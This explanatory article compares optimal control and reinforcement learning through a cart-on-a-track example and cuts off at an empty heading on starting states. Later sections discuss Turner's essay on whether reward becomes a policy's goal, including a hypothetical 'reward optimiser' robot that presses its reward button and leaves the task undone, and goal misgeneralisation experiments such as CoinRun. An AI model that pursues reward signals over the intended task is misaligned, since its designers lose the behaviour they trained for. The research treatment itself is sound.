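# Reward functions and cost functions: specifying what a learned controller should do

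## What do optimal control and reinforcement learning each ask the designer to write down?

Optimal control and reinforcement learning are two methods for designing controllers, which are rules that turn measurements of a system into commands. An autopilot, for example, reads altitude and airspeed and moves the control surfaces. With either method, the designer writes an objective instead of the rule itself, and an algorithm searches for a rule that scores well. In optimal control, the designer writes a cost for the algorithm to minimize, along with limits and end conditions that any solution must satisfy. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which returns a number at every time step, and the algorithm adjusts the controller to maximize the sum of those numbers.

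Both fields grew out of dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method from the 1950s for breaking a long sequence of decisions into single steps. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces their later split to where the work took place. Control engineers worked on physical machines, where stability and safety came first, while reinforcement-learning researchers worked mostly in simulators, where a program can fail repeatedly without damaging anything. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics, process control, energy systems and autonomous driving as areas that now use both. The two fields still use different terms, so a controller, a command and a plant in control engineering are called a policy, an action and an environment in reinforcement learning.

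### A cart, a track and a mark

The running example is a small cart on a straight track. It starts at rest 2 metres to the left of a mark and has to stop on the mark. The track extends half a metre past the mark on the right and half a metre past the starting point on the left. The motor can accelerate or brake the cart at up to 2 m/s².

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future commands, suffices to predict what happens next. For the cart these are its position $p$, measured from the mark, and its velocity $v$. Position alone would not do, since a cart 10 centimetres short of the mark may be standing still or moving at 2 m/s, and the two cases call for different commands. The command $u$ is the acceleration. If the controller issues a new command every $h = 0.1$ seconds, the cart moves from one step to the next according to

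$$p_{k+1} = p_k + h v_k + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 u_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + h u_k .$$

These equations are the cart's dynamics. For a general system with state $x$, the dynamics are written $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$. Real systems do not follow $f$ exactly. Vernade and colleagues point out that control texts usually account for this by adding a disturbance term to $f$, while reinforcement-learning texts replace $f$ with a probability distribution over next states.

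An open-loop controller plays back commands worked out beforehand. To get the cart to the mark, it might accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second, then brake at 2 m/s² for one second. By calculation, the cart stops exactly on the mark. But if it started 10 centimetres further to the right than assumed, it stops 10 centimetres past the mark, because the commands don't change to correct the error. A feedback (or closed-loop) controller computes each command from the latest measurement, so an error at one step changes the commands that follow. Researchers in both fields mostly want feedback controllers, but they obtain them in different ways.

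### The optimal control problem

In discrete time, with a horizon of $N$ steps, an optimal control problem looks like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise over } u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}: \quad & \Phi(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \quad k = 0,\dots,N-1, \\
& x_0 = x_{\text{init}}, \\
& x_k \in \mathcal{X}, \quad u_k \in \mathcal{U}, \\
& x_N = x_{\text{goal}} .
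\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\ell$ is the stage cost, which the controller incurs at every step, and $\Phi$ is the terminal cost, which depends only on the final state. The lines below the top one are conditions. The dynamics relate each state to the one before it, the initial and final states are boundary conditions, and the sets $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ contain the allowed states and commands. Not every problem includes all of these conditions. For instance, a designer may leave the final state free and rely on $\Phi$ to bring it close to the target.

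In optimal control, the designer writes a cost as a sum of terms and lists the constraints beneath it. The terms can be traded off against each other, so a solution may use a little more effort to reduce error. Constraints can't be traded off. A command sequence that violates one is not a solution, however low its cost, and if no sequence satisfies every constraint, the problem has no solution. Lee (2026) notes in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the constraints hold only at the sampled instants, so a path that satisfies them at every step may still clip an obstacle between two steps.

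For the cart, with five seconds (50 steps) to do the job, the problem becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & \sum_{k=0}^{49} \left( w_p\, p_k^2 + w_v\, v_k^2 + w_u\, u_k^2 \right) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \text{the cart's dynamics}, \\
& p_0 = -2, \quad v_0 = 0, \\
& -2.5 \le p_k \le 0.5, \quad -2 \le u_k \le 2, \\
& p_{50} = 0, \quad v_{50} = 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

There is no terminal cost, because the final state is fixed and such a cost would add the same constant to every candidate. The designer still has to choose three weights, $w_p$ on distance from the mark, $w_v$ on speed and $w_u$ on effort. The last line already requires the cart to reach the mark, so the weights determine only how it gets there.

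### The linear quadratic regulator

Suppose the designer drops the limits and the required final state, keeps the dynamics linear and the cost quadratic, and lets the horizon run on for ever. Under mild conditions the problem then has an exact solution, which a computer obtains from a single matrix equation. Engineers call the resulting controller the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. Its cost is

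$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left( x_k^\top Q\, x_k + u_k^\top R\, u_k \right),$$

and its form is a fixed gain matrix applied to the state, $u_k = -K x_k$. Once the model is settled, the designer's whole say in the matter lies in $Q$ and $R$. For the cart, $Q$ has $w_p$ and $w_v$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $R$ is the single number $w_u$. $Q$ puts a price on being away from the target and $R$ puts a price on effort. Some directions of the state may carry no price, but every nonzero command must cost something.

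Only the ratios matter, since doubling $Q$ and $R$ together leaves the best controller unchanged. Raising $Q$ relative to $R$ generally gives faster correction and larger commands, and raising $R$ gives gentler commands and a slower approach. Lee works out the gains for a mass driven by its acceleration in continuous time, which is the cart with very short time steps. The command is $u = -k_p p - k_v v$ with

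$$k_p = \sqrt{\frac{w_p}{w_u}}, \qquad k_v = \sqrt{\frac{w_v}{w_u} + 2\sqrt{\frac{w_p}{w_u}}} .$$

With $w_p = w_u = 1$ and no penalty on speed ($w_v = 0$), the gains are $k_p = 1$ and $k_v \approx 1.4$. The cart starts with an acceleration of 2 m/s², overshoots the mark by about 9 centimetres and comes back. Raising $w_v$ to 2 removes the overshoot but slows the approach. A designer who wants a faster approach might instead keep $w_v = 0$ and raise $w_p$ to 100. The position gain then becomes 10 and the first command is 20 m/s², ten times what the motor can deliver. The formula doesn't prevent this, because the limits were removed from the problem before it was applied.

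The meaning of the weights also depends on the units. The weight $w_p$ multiplies a squared position in m², while $w_v$ multiplies a squared speed in m²/s², so setting both to 1 does not make position and speed "equally important" in any useful sense. Lee advises designers to scale the variables deliberately before interpreting the weights.

### One cycle of model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) keeps the limits but requires more computation, because it solves a short optimal control problem at every time step while the system is running. Say the cart is 1.2 metres short of the mark and rolling towards it at 1 m/s. One cycle goes as follows.

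1. Measure. Sensors report the position, and a filter estimates the velocity. The estimate $(-1.2,\ 1)$ becomes the initial state of a fresh problem.
2. Predict. For any candidate sequence of commands, the model gives the path the cart would follow over the next $N$ steps.
3. Optimise. A solver searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost among those whose predicted path stays within the limits.
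4. Apply the first command. The motor receives the first acceleration in the best sequence and holds it for 0.1 seconds.
5. Repeat. The controller measures again, moves the window forward by one step and solves again.

The controller does not send the other $N-1$ commands to the motor, but it can use them as a starting guess for the next solve. Each plan is open-loop, but the controller as a whole is feedback because every command it sends depends on the newest measurement. With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and simple upper and lower limits, the problem in step 3 is a convex quadratic programme, for which solvers reliably find the global optimum. With nonlinear models, they usually find only a local one. In both cases, the whole cycle must finish within 0.1 seconds.

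The designer also chooses the horizon, which is how far ahead the controller plans. It has to be long enough to include the consequences of the first command. Lee gives a braking example with the same 2 m/s² limit. A cart moving at 1 m/s needs 0.25 metres to stop, so if only 0.15 metres remain before the boundary, no allowed command can keep it inside. At 2 m/s, the cart needs 1 metre and ten steps to stop. A three-step plan can then satisfy every limit while carrying the cart past the last point where braking could have kept it inside the boundary.

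A terminal cost can represent the costs incurred beyond the horizon. In the LQR setting with no constraints, if the terminal cost equals the cost LQR would incur from the final state onward, MPC issues exactly the same commands as LQR, whatever the length of the horizon.

### The reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process. Reiter and colleagues define this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model giving the probability of each next state, a stage cost and a discount factor. They treat MPC and reinforcement learning as two ways of approximately solving such a process. Most of the reinforcement-learning literature uses a reward $r$ instead of a cost, and in the simplest case the reward is the negative of the stage cost. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain all the past information relevant to the next state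 and reward. A single camera image of the cart doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't show velocity, though two successive images may.

The quantity to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$G_0 = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\, r(x_k, u_k, x_{k+1}) + \gamma^T g(x_T).$$

Here $g$ is an optional reward for the final state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A task that ends can use $\gamma = 1$, but for a task that never ends, a value below 1 keeps the sum finite if the rewards are bounded. MPC usually works with a finite horizon and $\gamma = 1$ (*From Shadow to Light*, 2025).

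An episode is one training run, which begins with a reset to a starting state and ends with a termination. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) includes the initial state and the set of goal states in the definition of a planning problem, along with the dynamics and the cost. For learning, the paper follows the common practice of returning the system to the initial state once it reaches a goal or uses up its allotted steps. The five-item definition of a Markov decision process includes neither a start nor a goal, so the designer supplies them through the resets, the terminations and the reward.

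The cart as a reward problem needs the following. Each reset places it at $p = -2$ with $v = 0$. The action is an acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s². At each step the reward is

$$r_k = -\left( w_p\, p_{k+1}^2 + w_v\, v_{k+1}^2 + w_u\, u_k^2 \right),$$

the form Lee uses for a robot that has to dock at a station. If the cart leaves the track, the episode terminates and the learner receives a penalty of $-C$. After 50 steps the episode ends in any case, and if the cart is then within 1 centimetre of the mark and slower than 1 centimetre per second, the learner receives a bonus $B$. The tolerance is there because a controller that learns by varying its commands at random will practically never hit zero exactly. The designer also sets $\gamma$, say to 0.99, at which a reward on the last step counts for about 0.61 of the same reward on the first.

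Training software reflects this division of labour. Isaac Lab's *Creating a Manager-Based RL Environment*, a tutorial for Nvidia's robot-learning framework, sets up a system similar to the example, a cart with a hinged pole on top, and runs 4,096 copies of it in parallel. The designer specifies observations, actions, events such as resets, rewards and terminations. An episode ends when the cart leaves the interval from −3 to 3 or when time runs out, and Isaac Lab flags time-outs separately to distinguish them from failures. Isaac Lab's *Creating a Manager-Based Base Environment* describes a simpler class for traditional robot control, which has no rewards or terminations.

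### How trial and error turns rewards into a policy

The learned controller is usually a neural network. During training, it maps each state to a probability distribution over commands, often a bell curve that another function squeezes into the motor's range. The distribution's spread makes the cart behave slightly differently from run to run, and learning depends on this variation.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is among the simplest algorithms of this kind. The program runs a batch of episodes with the current network and records every state, command and reward. It then works backwards through each episode and computes, for every step, the return from that step onwards, $G_k = r_k + \gamma G_{k+1}$. Finally it changes the network's parameters $\theta$ a little:

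$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\text{episodes}} \sum_k \gamma^k G_k \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_k \mid x_k).$$

$M$ is the number of episodes, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and $\pi_\theta(u \mid x)$ is the probability density that the network assigns to command $u$ in state $x$. The gradient points in the direction that makes the recorded command more likely, and the return scales the step. Commands that preceded high returns become more probable relative to commands that preceded low ones. The program then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated network.

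The formula uses only the reward's numerical value and, as Lee stresses, never differentiates the reward or the dynamics. The designer can therefore write a reward with jumps and if-then clauses, such as $B$ and $C$ above. The learner can also train on a real cart or a simulator without equations for the cart.

The weakness of the method is noise. A good braking command late in a bad run gets a poor score because of what surrounds it. Value functions help with this. The value $V^\pi(x)$ of a state is the return to expect when starting there and following policy $\pi$, and it satisfies a recursion that goes back to Bellman:

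$$V^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V^\pi(x') \,\right],$$

where $x'$ is the next state. A cart 0.3 metres past the mark and moving outwards at 1.5 m/s has 0.2 metres of track left and needs 0.56 metres to stop. It will leave the track whatever the policy does, so the value of that state is roughly $-C$, and no command issued there deserves much blame. Subtracting the value from the return leaves a measure of how much better or worse a run went than usual from that state. The average direction of the update stays the same, and a good estimate of the value makes single updates much less erratic. Algorithms that train a second network to estimate values go by the name of actor-critic methods, the policy being the actor and the value estimate the critic. Optimal control has the same object under the name cost-to-go, with the opposite sign.

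When training ends, the network maps states to commands directly. Running it takes one evaluation per step, where MPC needs a fresh optimisation.

### The two forms side by side

| Item | Cart as an optimal control problem | Cart as a reward problem |
|---|---|---|
| System | Equations for $p$ and $v$, which the solver uses | A simulator or a real cart to try commands on |
| Start | Condition $p_0 = -2$, $v_0 = 0$; in MPC, the latest measurement | Reset to $p = -2$, $v = 0$ |
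| Preferences along the way | Stage cost with weights $w_p, w_v, w_u$ | Reward with the same three weights |
| Finish | Condition $p_{50} = 0$, $v_{50} = 0$ | Bonus $B$ for ending close to the mark and nearly at rest |
| Motor limit | Condition $-2 \le u_k \le 2$ | Range of the action |
| Ends of the track | Condition $-2.5 \le p_k \le 0.5$ | Termination and penalty $C$ |
| Time | Horizon of 50 steps | Time-out after 50 steps |
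| Discounting | None | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
| Settings of the method | Solver; for MPC, also the length of the look-ahead | Network, step size, amount of random variation, number of episodes |

The task can also be written down in ways that differ from both columns. Lee's MPC version of a braking cart has no required final state, only a terminal cost on the remaining distance and speed, and his docking robot can have a graded terminal reward instead of an all-or-nothing bonus. A reinforcement-learning designer could also start each episode at a random point on the track, so that the policy trains from more than one position.

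## Is a reward just a cost with the sign changed?

Mathematically, yes. Let $\ell$ be the stage cost and set the reward to $r = -\ell$. The expected cost $J$ of a policy $\pi$ and its expected return $V$ are then the same number with opposite signs, as Vernade and colleagues write out in one line:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^k\, \ell(x_k, u_k)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^k\, r(x_k, u_k)\right] = -V(\pi).$$

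Two policies with expected costs of 30 and 40 have expected returns of −30 and −40. The policy with the lower expected cost always has the higher expected return, so the ranking of policies is the same in both problems, and so are the optimal policies.

The agreement also holds at every single step. Working backwards from the end of an undiscounted problem, optimal control computes a cost-to-go $C_k$ and reinforcement learning computes a value $W_k$:

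$$C_k(x) = \min_u \{\ell(x,u) + C_{k+1}(f(x,u))\}, \qquad W_k(x) = \max_u \{-\ell(x,u) + W_{k+1}(f(x,u))\}.$$

At the final state, $C_N$ is the terminal cost and $W_N$ is its negative. If $W_{k+1} = -C_{k+1}$, then for every command the right-hand bracket is the negative of the left-hand one. The command that minimises the cost therefore maximises the reward, and $W_k = -C_k$. Repeating this argument backwards from the final state gives the same result at every step.

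This argument needs everything except the sign to match: the dynamics, the starting state, the horizon, the discount factor, the constraints and the measurements available to the controller. The two versions of the cart problem above don't meet that condition, since they treat discounting, the finish and the ends of the track differently. If the designer removed those three differences, a small one would remain, because the reward scores the position after each command and the stage cost scores the position before it. That one is harmless. With both end states fixed, the two sums differ by $4w_p$ for every candidate path. (A constant added at every step can matter when the controller affects how long the episode lasts.)

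*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats reward design and cost design as the same task and matches up the terms that different fields use for it.

| Field | Score of a whole run | Score of one step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Return | Reward |
| Motion planning | −1 × cost | −1 × cost |
| Control theory | −1 × cost | −1 × cost |
| Evolutionary algorithms | Fitness | – |
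| Utility theory | Utility | – |
| Optimisation | Objective (to maximise or minimise) | – |
| No particular field | Performance metric, score | – |

Some of these terms match only loosely. Knox and colleagues point out that fitness may be an average over a handful of sample runs, whereas the matching terms in other fields refer to an expectation. In control, "cost" can refer to one step, one run or the expected total, and readers have to infer which from context. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a longer dictionary of terms, in which "learning" translates as solving a dynamic programming problem without a model.

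The fields also use costs and rewards differently. Control engineers usually write costs that are zero at the target and positive elsewhere, according to Vernade and colleagues, while a reward may take either sign. According to Georgiev and colleagues, planning researchers tend to count a resource such as time or energy, while reinforcement-learning researchers often adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. Neither habit follows from the mathematics. A designer could give a learner a reward equal to minus the joules consumed, and Georgiev and colleagues recommend something similar.

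### What the algorithm can work with

Suppose the cart's designer drops the quadratic cost and specifies the goal directly. The cost is 0 at each step where the cart is within 1 centimetre of the mark, and 1 at every other step. This is arguably a better statement of the task than the quadratic cost, because nobody has to choose weights.

Most MPC solvers cannot use this cost. A derivative-based solver improves a plan by calculating how the cost would change if each command changed slightly. When the planned path ends half a metre short of the mark, a slight change to any command leaves the cost at 1 for every step, so all the derivatives are zero and the solver has no direction in which to move. Under the quadratic cost, the same plan has derivatives that direct the solver towards the mark, so the quadratic is chosen partly to suit the solver. Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2025), in *A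 view on learning robust goal-conditioned value functions*, say that MPC typically uses quadratic costs because they are tractable and come with a stability theory, and that their weights are only indirectly linked to good behaviour.

Convexity matters as well as smoothness. Reiter and colleagues note that on a non-convex problem, where the solver may find only a local optimum, the result depends on the initial guess. Problems that involve contact between a robot's foot and the floor, or a pump that can only be on or off, belong to harder classes that need specialised solvers.

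Reinforcement learning can use the yes-or-no objective because its update needs only the reward's value, but learning this way takes many trials. Lawrence and colleagues observe that two policies can fail in very different ways under such a reward and get identical feedback. For example, a cart that stops 5 centimetres short scores the same as one that never moved.

MPC does not always need a smooth cost, because sampling-based MPC does without derivatives. Its simplest form, random shooting, draws many command sequences at random, simulates each one, adds up the costs and picks the sequence with the lowest total. The cross-entropy method repeats this several times, drawing each new batch from around the best sequences of the last. Either method would accept the yes-or-no cost. But Reiter and colleagues report that sampling can handle limits on the state only through penalties or by discarding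 samples, and that it scales poorly as the horizon and the number of commands grow. Derivative-based optimisation typically scales linearly with the horizon.

A reward can also depend on quantities that no sensor on the real machine measures. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, a fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The controller reads 92 magnetic measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. The physicists care about the plasma's outline, which they cannot measure directly, so a conventional controller has to reconstruct it during the experiment. The outline is available in the simulator, so the reward can score it during training. On the real machine, the network maps raw measurements directly to voltages,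 so the outline does not need to be computed.

### Constraints, stability and computing time

Reiter and colleagues summarise the practical differences in a table, which they describe as simplified and subject to exceptions.

| Property | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| State | Specific to the model | Almost arbitrary |
| Model | Differentiable, or simulated during operation | Simulated beforehand |
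| Uncertainty | Guarantees if the uncertainty is known | Probabilistic guarantees |
| Stability | Strong theory | Minor theory |
| Constraints | Inherent | Hard to achieve |
| Computation during operation | High | Low |
| Computation beforehand | Low | High |
| Adaptability | Inherent | Needs retraining |
| Generalisation | Inherent | Poor outside the training distribution |

The stability row is directly connected to the form of the objective. A controller is asymptotically stable if the system settles at the target and stays there. Engineers usually prove this by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the target and falls along every path the controller produces. Such proofs need a suitable resting point where the system can stay at zero cost. The cart's quadratic cost has such a point, but a reward of +1 for every metre a robot walks does not, so the standard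 proofs do not apply to it. Much of the theory therefore depends on the convention that the cost is zero at the target.

In the constraints row, "inherent" means inherent given the model, because MPC checks its limits on the paths the model predicts. As for the computing-time rows, the time a neural network takes to produce a command has a tight upper bound, but a solver for nonlinear MPC often has no such bound and may fail to return any plan that respects the limits. On the tokamak, each command must be ready within a tenth of a millisecond.

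Reiter and colleagues also collected 17 studies that compare the two methods on a specific application, five of them with real-world experiments. Where a good model was available, most of the studies found MPC better, though often by a small margin. Its cost was less than 4% lower in two studies and 16% lower in a third. Reinforcement learning did better in drone racing and in some studies with poor models, but the studies with poor models had not tried robust versions of MPC. The small margins are about what one would expect from the equivalence, since two good optimisers with the same objective and an accurate model should reach similar costs.

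### When the objective acts

MPC evaluates its cost every time it solves, so changing the cost changes the next command. Suppose the cart is 1.2 metres short of the mark and rolling towards it at 1 m/s, with $w_p = w_u = 1$ and $w_v = 0$. If no limit is active and the terminal cost is the LQR one, MPC issues the LQR command, about −0.2 m/s². An operator who finds the approach too fast raises $w_v$ to 2. The next solve from the same state gives about −0.8 m/s², and the cart brakes harder from then on. In *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies*, Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) describe this as modularity, meaning that an engineer can redesign the cost, the model or the constraints without changing the others.

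A learned controller's reward normally exists only in the training program. Tracey and colleagues state that nothing computes it during deployment, so editing the reward function after training has no effect on the controller until somebody trains it further. In a task with two X-points (places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma vanishes), they took a trained controller, made the reward stricter about the X-points' positions and resumed training. In simulation, the average position error fell 57%, from 0.67 to 0.29 centimetres. A control group given the same extra training with the old reward reached only 0.54, so most of the gain came from the changed reward. Errors in plasma current and outline were slightly larger than in the control group, but the differences were not statistically significant.

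That extra training is slow. The simulator takes about five hours to produce one episode of 10,000 steps, and training a controller used to take days to weeks. Tracey and colleagues reduced the training time, for instance by starting from a controller that already does a similar task.

This division has exceptions. A designer can give the network its target as an input, as Lawrence and colleagues do when they train "goal-conditioned" policies. A new target then takes effect at once if training covered similar targets. Classical control also includes controllers computed in advance, such as LQR. Changing the weights in an LQR design has no effect until the engineer recomputes the gain, though that takes a fraction of a second. Some designs combine the two approaches by using a learned value function as the terminal cost in an MPC controller. If an engineer changes the stage cost, the planned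 steps follow the new preferences, but the value function still reflects the old reward.

### Does the reward become the controller's goal?

MPC uses its objective each time it chooses an action. A learned controller uses only its trained parameters, which may or may not make it pursue the reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, argues that in general they don't. The essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO.

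Turner starts from the update rule, in which the return only scales the change to the network's parameters. A high reward strengthens whatever computation produced the commands that came before it. The reward is not an input to the network, and nothing in the rule makes the network represent it. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the network is recognising rubbish and moving an arm, so those computations grow stronger. Turner sees the reward as a tool for shaping the network and thinks it is a mistake to read it as a measure of how good each outcome is.

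The opposite case is a "reward optimiser", which the essay defines as a system that reliably chooses the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. The tidying robot would be one if it chose the button and left the rubbish on the floor.

Turner answers two obvious objections. The first is that convergence theorems guarantee an optimal policy. They do so only under conditions such as trying every action in every state repeatedly, which no real robot could survive. The second is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce a policy that seeks reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue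 food, company and other things that used to accompany it.

The main counter-argument is about scope. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise reward. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero search through future moves while they play, and a system that plans against an explicit reward is optimising it almost literally. MPC is the clearest case. Turner's essay covers only model-free methods, so the disagreement is partly about how much of the field that leaves out. A language model is also trained on text about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have reward-seeking computations for that learning to strengthen. Turner now considers that outcome more likely than in 2022.

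Distinguishing the training algorithm from the trained network resolves much of the dispute. The algorithm pushes the network towards higher return, and in situations it samples often enough, the network will behave much as a return-maximiser would. In other situations, the reward has never had any influence. Suppose the cart steers by camera and, in every training episode, the mark is half a metre before the right-hand end of the track. "Stop on the mark" and "stop half a metre before the end" then earn the same return, so the reward doesn't determine which one the network learns. The designer will find out which it learned if someone repaints the mark elsewhere on the track.

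### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. The program constantly generates new levels, so memorising a route doesn't help. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to random places that the player could reach.

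The trained agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but its goal doesn't. They distinguish it from a wrong reward, under which the unwanted behaviour scores well. This agent scored badly on a reward that correctly specified the goal.

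The researchers also examined what the agent had learned instead of seeking the coin. PPO trains both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic), so they could study each separately. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to value being at the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to pursue the coin.

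The effect appears in more than one game. Agents trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, agents trained on a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was as consistent with seeking yellow things as with seeking lines, so the experimenters cannot call that choice wrong without saying which they meant.

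A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how little the agent pursued the coin. Its standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly above the 55.50% baseline for coins picked up in passing. The paper suggests that better avoidance of monsters and lava may explain the difference.

More varied training helps. In the original study, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

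The amount of variety needed depends on the task, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a little may not be enough. If returns are scaled so that the best possible is 1, and the real goal and its stand-in differ in 1% of the training levels, a policy that follows the stand-in everywhere loses at most 0.01 of its average return. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so a run that stops within 0.01 of it may well stop at the wrong policy. In two of their three maze tasks, ordinary training on random levels went wrong until the two goals differed in about 10% of the levels, while 1% was enough in the third.

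Their remedy is to train the policy to minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's return in a level and the best return possible there. A policy that runs to the corner has no regret while the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't, so a program that picks high-regret levels will keep training the policy on cases that ordinary training neglects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on any mixture of levels. Existing algorithms only approximately minimise worst-case regret. They did better than ordinary training in most cases, but in the hardest task one of them did worse because its estimate of the best possible return was wrong. The method also needs a generator that can produce the levels where the policy fails, and a reward that is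 correct in those levels.

These experiments support one part of Turner's argument, that a correct reward need not produce the matching goal. They are weaker evidence about reward-seeking itself, because even an agent that chased coins would not have been a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, and the agents did learn to chase coins when their training had some variety. All of this evidence comes from games and small mazes, where an experimenter can move the goal at will.

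### The right cost with the wrong predictions

As long as somebody gives MPC the target's true position, it doesn't fail the way the CoinRun agent did. If the target moves, the engineer changes one number in the cost, and the next plan goes to the new position. MPC can still fail if its predictions are wrong.

Suppose a knock leaves the cart moving at 2 m/s with 1 metre of track ahead. The model's braking limit is 2 m/s², which would stop the cart in exactly 1 metre, so the solver finds a plan that respects every limit. But the brakes have worn and deliver only 1.5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the cart is moving at 1.85 m/s with 0.81 metres left, and it would need 0.86 metres to stop even at the model's braking limit. No plan now satisfies the constraints, and even with full braking the cart runs off the end at 1 m/s. The cost and the constraint were both correct, and measuring again at every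 step revealed the problem only when it was too late to fix.

Langosco and colleagues would call this a capability failure, because the controller aims at the right place but can't get there. They argue that goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous, because a competent system can steer itself into arbitrarily bad states, but a capability failure is still dangerous in a heavy machine with worn brakes. The MPC failure is easier to diagnose, because an engineer can compare the predicted path with the measured one and see the braking error, while a network has no written goal to inspect. A learned controller can have both problems, since training it in a simulator that models the brakes wrongly could produce the same kind of error.

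Smaller errors usually do less harm. Reiter and colleagues report that MPC often performs remarkably well with an imperfect model, because the controller corrects its plan with each new measurement. For larger errors, the designer can plan for several models at once. Lawrence and colleagues use a scenario-based method, in which the controller predicts a separate path for each version of the system and looks for a first command that all versions can share while every path stays within the limits. If the versions include braking limits of 2 and 1.5 m/s², the cart must keep at least 1.33 metres of track ahead of it at 2 m/s. The guarantee covers only the versions included. Domain randomisation is a similar method in reinforcement learning. It varies the simulator from episode to episode and relies on the real system falling somewhere within the range.

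A designer can also leave the model wrong and adjust the cost to compensate. Banker and colleagues cite results showing that MPC can reach optimal performance with an imperfect model if its cost is flexible enough and is learned well, but how to find such a cost in practice is still an open question. An engineer can't read the resulting weights as a record of what the designer wanted, because part of each weight corrects for the model's errors.

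## Where do the start, the finish and the time limit go?

Minimizing a cost and maximizing its negative as a reward rank controllers in the same order only if the two problems start and end the same way. In optimal control, the designer writes the start and end conditions as equations alongside the cost. In reinforcement learning, the designer has to build them from resets, termination rules, rewards and time-outs, each of which can change which controller is best.

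### Boundary conditions in optimal control

The initial state is normally given, but the final state and the final time can each be fixed or free.

The cart problem fixes both the final state and the finishing time, since the cart must be at rest on the mark after exactly five seconds. Such a requirement can be impossible to meet. With a 2 m/s² motor, the fastest trip takes two seconds, so the problem would have no solution if the time were set to 1.9 seconds.

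If the final state is free, a terminal cost has to draw the cart towards the mark. Suppose the only running cost is squared acceleration, integrated over time, and the cart must be at rest after five seconds but may stop anywhere. With a terminal cost of $p^2$ it stops about 18 centimetres short, because moving closer would raise the acceleration cost by more than it lowered the terminal cost. With $10p^2$ it stops about 2 centimetres short, and no finite weight brings it exactly to the mark.

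If the final time is free, the solver also optimizes how long the trip takes. The least effort for a trip of $T$ seconds that ends on the mark is $48/T^3$, as long as the motor stays within its limit. A slower trip always takes less effort, so there is no best duration unless the designer adds a penalty for time to the cost function. With a penalty of 1 per second, the total is $T + 48/T^3$, which is smallest at about 3.5 seconds. If the designer had fixed the trip at five seconds, the same penalty would have added 5 to every candidate's total and left their ranking unchanged.

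An MPC plan usually ends before the task does. Besides a terminal cost, the designer can add a terminal set, which restricts the states in which the plan may end. The set usually contains states from which a known controller can keep the system within its limits forever. For the cart, a simple choice is the set of all states in which it stands still on the track. If the solver finds a plan that ends there and the model is right, a valid plan also exists at the next step, because the solver can drop the first command of the old plan and add a zero command at the end. The horizon must be long enough for the cart to stop.

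### Starting states in reinforcement learning

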